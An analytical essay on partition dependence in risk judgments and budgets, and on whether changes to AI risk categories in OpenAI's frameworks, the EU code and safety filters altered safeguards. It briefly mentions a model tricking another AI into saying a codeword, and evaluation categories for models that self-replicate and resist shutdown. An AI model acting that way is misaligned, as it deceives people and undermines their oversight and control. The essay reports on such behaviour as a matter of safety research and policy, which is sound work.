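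Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans, compared with 42 to 144 people in the original samples. The table shows the average answers in the replication and, in brackets, the probability that an even split would give.

| Event | Wording that suggests two outcomes | Wording that suggests more outcomes |
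|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% (50%) | 27% (14%) |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 28% (50%) | 25% (14%) |
| IBM's share price rises most out of 30 | 20% (50%) | 18% (3%) |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 57% (50%) | 67% (71%) |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 60% (50%) | 48% (10%) |

The second wording should raise the estimate on the weekday question, and it did, so the wording doesn't simply make people give lower numbers. The evidence for the lacrosse question was weak, and there was no clear effect for IBM. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original studies.

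Ding and Feldman also repeated a test of how wording affects decisions. People chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose the most. In 2003, 23% took the bet with the first wording and 11% with the second. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so there was no sign of the effect. However, some people in the original study received real money according to their choice, while everyone in the replication received the same fixed payment.

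Ding and Feldman call their replication "mostly successful", but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". "Mixed" is the better description for budgeting purposes, because the only test of a decision failed. But these studies changed only the wording of a question. Experiments that split categories in the list itself have found larger effects on how people divide money.

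### From judgments to budgets

*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* describes an experiment in which graduate students divided imaginary financial aid among six income groups. One version of the list had five groups below $75,000 a year and one above, while the other had one below and five above. An even split among the groups would give families below $75,000 83% of the money in the first version and 17% in the second. The paper argues that people usually compromise between an even split and their own preferences, such as helping the neediest families.

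*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that the way options were grouped affected how people divided money among beneficiaries and what they chose to consume, an effect called partition dependence. *Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) repeated three of the five experiments with 607 people and found the effect again. In one experiment, the difference between groups was 2.12 standard deviations, which is still very large but smaller than the original 3.54. In another, it fell from 1.34 to 0.43.

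Companies show a similar pattern. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) used historical records to show that firms with several divisions spread investment more evenly across them than one would expect. Economists had usually blamed office politics, with managers of weak divisions fighting for money. Bardolet and colleagues therefore asked experienced managers to divide capital within an imaginary firm, where nobody had a division to defend. The managers' allocations still changed with how the firm was divided.

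The experiments are stronger evidence than the firms' records. A firm may create extra divisions in a part of the business because it already plans to invest there, so the records alone can't show that the divisions caused the spending.

Here is how the same tendency could affect an AI safety budget. Suppose a company has 100 units of money to spend. After careful thought, its staff would give 30 to misuse, 50 to malfunction and 20 to systemic risks. But they end up halfway between this judgment and an even split over the categories. If *w* is the weight of the even split, each risk receives:

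budget = (1 − *w*) × considered amount + *w* × 100 × (its categories / all categories)

With three categories and *w* at one half, misuse gets half of 30 plus half of 33.3, or about 32. Splitting misuse into fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation makes five categories, three of them misuse, so an even split would give misuse 60.

| Risk | Considered amount | Three categories | Misuse split in three | Malfunction split in three |
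|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30 | 31.7 | 45 | 25 |
| Malfunction | 50 | 41.7 | 35 | 55 |
| Systemic | 20 | 26.7 | 20 | 20 |

Splitting misuse cuts the money for malfunction from about 42 to 35 and moves malfunction from first place to second, although neither the risks nor the evidence about them has changed. Whoever writes the list could move the money for misuse anywhere from 25 to 45 just by changing the categories.

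The result depends on the weight of one half, which is invented. With a weight of one tenth, splitting misuse would raise its budget only from about 30 to 33. The result also depends on the order of decisions. If the staff kept the weight at one half but first divided the money among the three original risks, then divided the misuse budget among its three parts, misuse would still get about 32 in total.

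Published taxonomies could produce large shifts of this kind. A budget split evenly across the seven MIT domains would give each about 14%. Splitting it evenly across the 24 subdomains would give 25% to AI system safety, which has six of them, and 8% to privacy and security, which has two. No company is known to budget this way, but one that did would need to choose which level of the taxonomy to use.

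Spreading money evenly is a sensible way to avoid neglecting a risk when staff have no idea which one is worst, but it can waste money when they do know. *Factors impacting effective altruism*, another replication, found that people like to spread donations over several charities even when this makes the money less effective.

### Do expertise, stakes or warnings help?

Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people's knowledge of the subject increased, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. People who understand probability very well may therefore still be vulnerable to it when the questions are outside their field.

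The evidence that experience reduces partition dependence is weaker for budgets. Fox, Ratner and Lieb reported a smaller effect among people with more relevant experience, but Li found no sign of this difference in the replication. Ding and Feldman also describe a study in which researchers grouped job applicants by a characteristic such as nationality or university, and experienced recruiters chose applicants who varied more on that characteristic.

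Higher stakes don't reliably remove the effect either. Camerer, Sonnemann and colleagues studied prediction markets, where people bet on future events and lose money if they are wrong. According to The Journalist's Resource, their 2013 study found the bias in laboratory and sports markets that the researchers had set up, and patterns consistent with it in existing markets for economic statistics and horse races. The effect doesn't always appear when little is at stake, though. In three experiments with 300 people choosing sweets from bowls, another team found no reliable effect of how the sweets were grouped, even after closely copying the original method.

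Warnings have had little testing, but they probably wouldn't be enough, since telling people to look for gaps in the fault tree only partly worked. Letting people give a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people's ranges also shift with the number of possibilities.

Another approach is to correct the answers afterwards. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, treat an expert's reported probability as a mixture of the expert's real belief, partition dependence, and the influence of earlier answers, then estimate the real belief. In the budget example, someone who saw 45 for misuse and knew the even split had a weight of one half could work back to the considered amount of 30. In practice,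 the weight has to be estimated from the data, and it may differ from person to person.

*How Many Alternatives?* points out that people can reasonably dispute which list of risks is correct, and that a list may be incomplete. Misuse could be kept as one category or split into ten, and neither number is neutral. Instead of relying on a single list, a company could have staff set the budget twice, using lists that divide the risks differently, and discuss any large differences between the two budgets before spending the money.

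### Choosing categories for a ranking

Officials who compare environmental and safety risks also have to group hazards, because they can't rank thousands of them one by one. In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue that this grouping involves value choices that can change the ranking. They suggest that most organisations should begin by grouping risks by the events that set off the harm, or by what enters the environment, such as a pollutant, and then adjust the categories and borrow from several schemes.

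Morgan and colleagues propose four tests for a good set of categories:

| Test | What the categories should do |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Include every relevant risk, count none twice, and allow comparison on the same measures |
| Fit with the organisation | Match existing responsibilities and data, and be narrow enough to guide action |
| Fairness | Balance the interests of the different people affected |
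| Fit with human judgment | Be simple, few enough to rank, and chosen with framing effects in mind |

The last test includes a warning about the "lamp-post effect", where people divide well-understood risks more finely than poorly understood ones. For example, a security team might list five kinds of prompt injection because its engineers can tell them apart, but have only one entry for harm to society. Combined with partition dependence, this effect could steer money towards the risks people have already studied most.

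The tests also conflict, because narrow categories make it easier to assign a job to somebody but produce a longer list that is harder to rank. Saeri and colleagues faced this trade-off when they surveyed experts on the MIT subdomains. They accept that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national weapons programmes and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools, which may need different responses. But the experts were already rating every risk they knew about under two scenarios, as well as who was vulnerable and who was responsible, and more categories would have made the survey unmanageable.

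Their list also fails parts of the consistency test. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". AI welfare was hard to compare with the other risks because none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covered harm to AI systems. The experts found the question so awkward that Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low score doesn't mean it is unimportant.

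The National Academies report that several public bodies, including the US Army Corps of Engineers, have adopted risk-ranking methods from this line of research. That suggests officials find the methods practical, but it doesn't show that categories passing the four tests produce more stable rankings.

### What is known about AI risks

No published experiment seems to have given people different divisions of the same AI risks and compared their judgments or budgets. Saeri and colleagues have the most relevant data, but all their experts used the same list, so the results can't show whether a different list would have changed their judgments.

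That study's severity question would be an easy place to test whether the number of categories changes people's answers. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An even split would put 20% on catastrophe. Assuming companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts' average for catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Those averages could reflect what the experts believed, or the five-level format could have pulled some answers towards 20%. Giving a second group only three levels, or dividing catastrophe into two, would help separate these explanations.

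Splitting a category can also lower its rank, depending on how people vote. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, while 22.1% chose large-scale disinformation and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared reality. If the last two had been merged, and everyone who chose either had chosen the merged category, it would have come first unless at least about 17% of experts had picked both. This kind of vote-splitting doesn't require any bias. Splitting a category could therefore increase its share of a budget divided among the entries but knock it out of first place in a poll.

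Dividing a risk into alternative ways it could happen tends to raise its judged probability, but dividing it into steps that must all happen could lower it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimates the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several premises that would all have to be true. Carlsmith warns that the result may be too sensitive to the number of premises, because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If someone never goes above 90%, a near-certain premise gets 90%, but the same premise divided into three steps gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Carlsmith didn't test whether people's estimates shift in this way.

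## Have changes to AI risk categories changed the safeguards?

Changing the categories in a safety filter can change what it catches. There is much weaker evidence that changing the categories in company and government policies changes safeguards. Most of it shows only that a category and a safeguard changed at about the same time, or that one changed without the other.

### What would count as evidence?

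The best evidence would come from an organisation that added, split or dropped one category and published enough for outsiders to compare its safeguards before and after. Outsiders would also need to compare a category the organisation did not change, because safeguards change for other reasons, such as new laws or a bigger safety team.

Suppose a company runs ten persuasion tests and ten cyberattack tests before each release. It drops persuasion from its list of risks, and a year later it runs four persuasion tests and eight cyberattack tests. The company cut six persuasion tests, but it also cut two cyberattack tests even though cyberattacks stayed on the list. If it would have cut two persuasion tests anyway, dropping the category led it to cut the other four.

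The main confound is that a company may drop a category because it already thinks the risk is low. It would then have cut the four missing tests even if the category had stayed on the list. Similarly, a company that adds a category for a growing risk would probably have strengthened its safeguards anyway. Researchers would also have to count tests by what they measure. If they counted by heading, removing the persuasion heading would remove every persuasion test from the count, even if staff still ran it.

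### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for managing its models' most dangerous capabilities. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and could release a model only if its ratings were medium or below once safeguards were in place.

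The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. The table compares ratings from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The ratings before the change come from the *o3-mini system card* and the *GPT-4.5 system card*, and those after it come from the *o3 and o4-mini system card* and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

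| Category | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 | o3 and o4-mini | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | No rating | No rating |
| CBRN (later biological and chemical only) | Medium | Medium | Below high | High |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Below high | High |
| Autonomy (later self-improvement only) | Medium | Low | Below high | Below high |

OpenAI no longer rates its models for persuasion risk, though it says it still studies how persuasive they are. Before the change, its persuasion tests included MakeMeSay, in which a model tries to trick another AI into saying a codeword. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports in a blog post that GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, more often than any other model tested. A high persuasion rating would have blocked a release under the old rules, but no persuasion result can block one under the new rules. The change made no difference to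 o3-mini or GPT-4.5, which were both below the limit.

These ratings are some evidence against the simplest version of the confound, that OpenAI dropped persuasion because its tests showed little risk. Both models had the same rating for persuasion as for CBRN, and OpenAI kept most of CBRN. However, "medium" may have meant much less harm in one category than in the other. OpenAI's stated reason is that the framework now covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A manipulated election could do great harm without deaths or financial losses that can be clearly counted, so defining severe harm in these units largely determines whether persuasion qualifies.

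OpenAI now relies on other safeguards against persuasion. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws for showing where AI content came from. It describes its investigations as ongoing, so they can't have been a response to removing persuasion from its risk categories. The change mainly eliminated a threshold that applied before release.

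Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework, while Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The same revision abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings in every category. Cybersecurity is a poor comparison category because its rules changed on the same day.

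Keeping a risk on a company's list seems to affect its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and that the company significantly strengthened its protections as a result. The framework required strong safeguards at that level. But this is only a correlation between tracking a risk and guarding against it. Any company would have a reason to add protections if its model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without help, whether or not cybersecurity was on its list.

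### One category becomes three

OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three categories in April 2025. It kept one of them, AI self-improvement, as a tracked category with thresholds. If a model reaches the high threshold, OpenAI must meet a set security standard. At the critical threshold, it must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The other two risks became "research categories", which have no thresholds of their own. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation covers models that copy themselves, acquire resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI commits to studying both risks and developing ways to measure them. It argues that they need different tests from self-improvement, and that nobody yet understands well enough how they would lead to severe harm.

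OpenAI's framework doesn't list spending by category, so it doesn't show whether autonomy got more money after the split, as partition dependence might lead one to expect. The ratings don't show this either, because those for o3-mini and GPT-4.5 covered autonomy as a whole and no rating since the split has the same scope.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list. Its stated reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which has little to do with whether the risk is low. Although the category no longer has thresholds, OpenAI still builds safeguards against requests for help with weapons and tests whether its models refuse them.

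### The EU code brings manipulation back

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that developers who follow it must always assess: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, turned the code into a template for companies, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A company that followed the template would also review other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, and add to the original four any that its model made serious.

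In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework. OpenAI (2026) says it is meant to show how the company meets new legal requirements, including the EU code and a Californian law, and that the first, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation of its approach. The table compares the code's four risks with both documents and with xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Risk in the EU code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | xAI's system card |
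|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Three tiers | Capability assessment |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Three tiers | Capability assessment |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; related risks under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Assessment of model behaviour |
| Harmful manipulation | Not included | Listed, with no tiers | Capability assessment |

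The law probably did cause OpenAI to list manipulation again, since the new document's stated purpose is to comply with it. A safeguard that changed is harder to find. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the company's approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI was already monitoring for influence operations in April 2025, when manipulation wasn't in its framework. The other categories didn't gain much either, because the upper tiers for cyber offence and CBRN repeat the Preparedness Framework's thresholds almost word for word.

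Other companies have treated manipulation differently. xAI assesses it before release, alongside CBRN and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company was interested in the risk before the code existed, since its researchers published tests of persuasion in March 2024, but it made the addition two months after the final version of the code, which suggests that the code had an influence.

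These differences may arise partly because the companies mean different things by "manipulation". METR's template includes attempts to manipulate high-stakes decision-makers, such as a long private conversation with a finance minister. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Monitoring works fairly well for campaigns, because many accounts that behave alike leave a pattern. A single private conversation may not, so the case for testing before release is stronger if the category includes such conversations.

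### From safety to security in the UK

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The British institute dropped bias from its scope, so comparing safeguards against bias with those against biological weapons could help test whether the change had an effect. Any effect would be indirect, because the institute mostly studies and tests models, while companies decide which safeguards to build. Showing one would require evidence that companies' protections against bias weakened relative to their protections against biological weapons, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Even with that evidence, the British change would be only one of several possible causes, since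 the American government had revoked the previous administration's main order on AI a month earlier.

### What a filter does with a harm that isn't on its list

Safety filters are easier to study because researchers can change the categories and run the same test again. A filter trained on a fixed list of categories learns from examples people have labelled with them. It scores each new text on every category and flags the text if any score is high enough.

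Suppose the list covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a user asks for a friendly email that will persuade employees to hand over their passwords. The request fits none of these categories, so every score is low and the filter lets it through. The filter would catch a harm outside the list only if the text happened to resemble something on it.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and from WildGuardTest, which comes from a collection that includes phishing, malware and privacy violations. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

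| Filter | OpenAI's dataset | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.789 | 0.121 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.788 | 0.768 |

If everything OpenAI's filter flagged in WildGuardTest was harmful, a score of 0.121 means it caught only about 6% of the harmful prompts. Missing categories are a plausible reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the WildGuard collection also includes prompts written to get around safeguards, and the two filters differ in their training as well as their category lists.

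A second test by Ghosh and colleagues is much closer to an experiment. They had built a filter with 12 core categories and nine more specific ones, including fraud, malware and manipulation. The nine came from annotators, who could choose "other" and describe any harm missing from the core list. Ghosh and colleagues then removed the nine categories and measured how well the filter separated safe from unsafe text.

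| Test | With the nine categories | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dataset, prompts | 0.759 | 0.789 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 0.833 | 0.816 |
| WildGuardTest, replies | 0.771 | 0.753 |
| XSTest, replies | 0.847 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.787 |

Removing the categories made the filter worse on three of the four tests and better on OpenAI's dataset. This is fairly direct evidence that the category list affects what a filter catches. The average effect is small, though, and each score averages only three training runs.

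### Filters that read a policy

Some filters take a written policy describing the forbidden content as part of their instructions each time they classify a text. To cover a new harm, the developer writes a new description instead of collecting thousands of examples and retraining the filter.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their filter on four categories they had left out of the training policy: financial, medical and legal advice, and requests for explicit images. It scored between 0.70 and 0.90. When they also trained it on conversations in which a chatbot had to follow rules about permitted topics, all four scores rose, to between 0.75 and 0.94. The added conversations were unrelated to the new harms, so the filter had probably become better at following written rules in general.

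The new categories may not have been very new, however, because the original list already included "unauthorized advice" and "sexual", which are close to all four of them. Ghosh and colleagues also generated the test prompts artificially, and real requests may be harder to judge. A fairer test would use a harm unlike anything in the training data and compare the filter's results with and without the written description.

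A filter can also fail on familiar categories. Mo and colleagues trained several filters on most of GuardZoo but held back all the conversations from two of its source datasets. The filter based on Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.3 out of 100 at detecting unsafe conversations from the sources it had trained on, and 36.9 on the two it hadn't seen. Training and both tests used the same 15 categories, so the labels alone can't explain the drop. A filter's poor score on an unfamiliar dataset is therefore weak evidence that its list of categories is too short.

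Adding a category can weaken protection against the old ones. When Mo and colleagues trained single filters on five groups of harms, one group after another, the filters became worse at naming categories overall. They avoided much of this decline in their own system by training a small separate filter for each group and leaving the earlier ones unchanged. A "router" then selected which of them would process each conversation.

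The comparison somewhat favours their system, because they retrained the router on a sample from all the groups, old and new. When the single filters were trained on all the categories at once, the best of them named them almost as well (70.5, compared with 71.0). The loss therefore seems to come from adding categories one at a time. A company could avoid it by retraining on the whole list, but that would cost more.

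### Matching safeguards to risks

Changing a risk's category should affect a safeguard most when the safeguard is specific to that risk, but many safeguards aren't specific to one risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents and sorted them into 23 subcategories. The two largest were testing and auditing (127 mitigations) and risk management (125). Many of the proposals didn't specify which risk they were meant to reduce.

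The MIT AI Risk Initiative treats this as a problem, since misinformation and dangerous capabilities probably need different remedies. It also means that dropping a category could leave many safeguards in place. A company that stopped tracking persuasion would still have its whistleblowing channel and incident response team, but might lose a persuasion test or a release threshold. The counts cover only what the documents proposed, and the researchers warn that these figures don't measure how important each measure is or how many companies have adopted it.

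The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one for risks and one for the people and organisations involved. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts. The mapping can show which risks lawmakers rarely mention, but not whether a law changed anyone's safeguards, because it doesn't record what companies did afterwards. Researchers could still use it to find a risk that one country added to its laws and a similar country left out, and then compare safeguards in the two countries.

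Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to AI incidents. For each of 9,705 entries in three incident archives, they had a language model extract any responses described in one news article. They then classified the 6,893 usable results using MIT's 23 types of mitigation and nine they added, such as court action, compensation and denial.

The nine added categories received between 37% and 42% of all labels, depending on the archive. Adding them therefore greatly changed the record of how people respond to AI incidents, although the responses themselves had not changed. Some of the difference was relabelling, since the most common addition, incident investigation, overlaps with MIT's older types for incident response and for auditing.

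The annotators' pooled kappa of 0.76 suggests the labels are reliable enough for broad patterns. But the two annotators chose the same set of labels for only 81 of 300 entries, and their kappa for one rare type, protections against conflicts of interest, was 0.17. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that news reports cover lawsuits and fines more than engineering fixes, which companies rarely announce. They recorded what the articles reported and did not check whether companies kept their promises or the responses worked. If privacy incidents were followed by more fines than other incidents, for example, that would be only a correlation, and the reason might be that privacy regulators have the power to impose fines.

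One case shows how a category can lead to a safeguard. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several violations the authority had identified, and restored the service that spring. The order explains the block much better than the breach alone, because ChatGPT remained available in other countries. But Italy hadn't changed its categories. The change came when the regulator enforced a privacy law that had applied since 2018.
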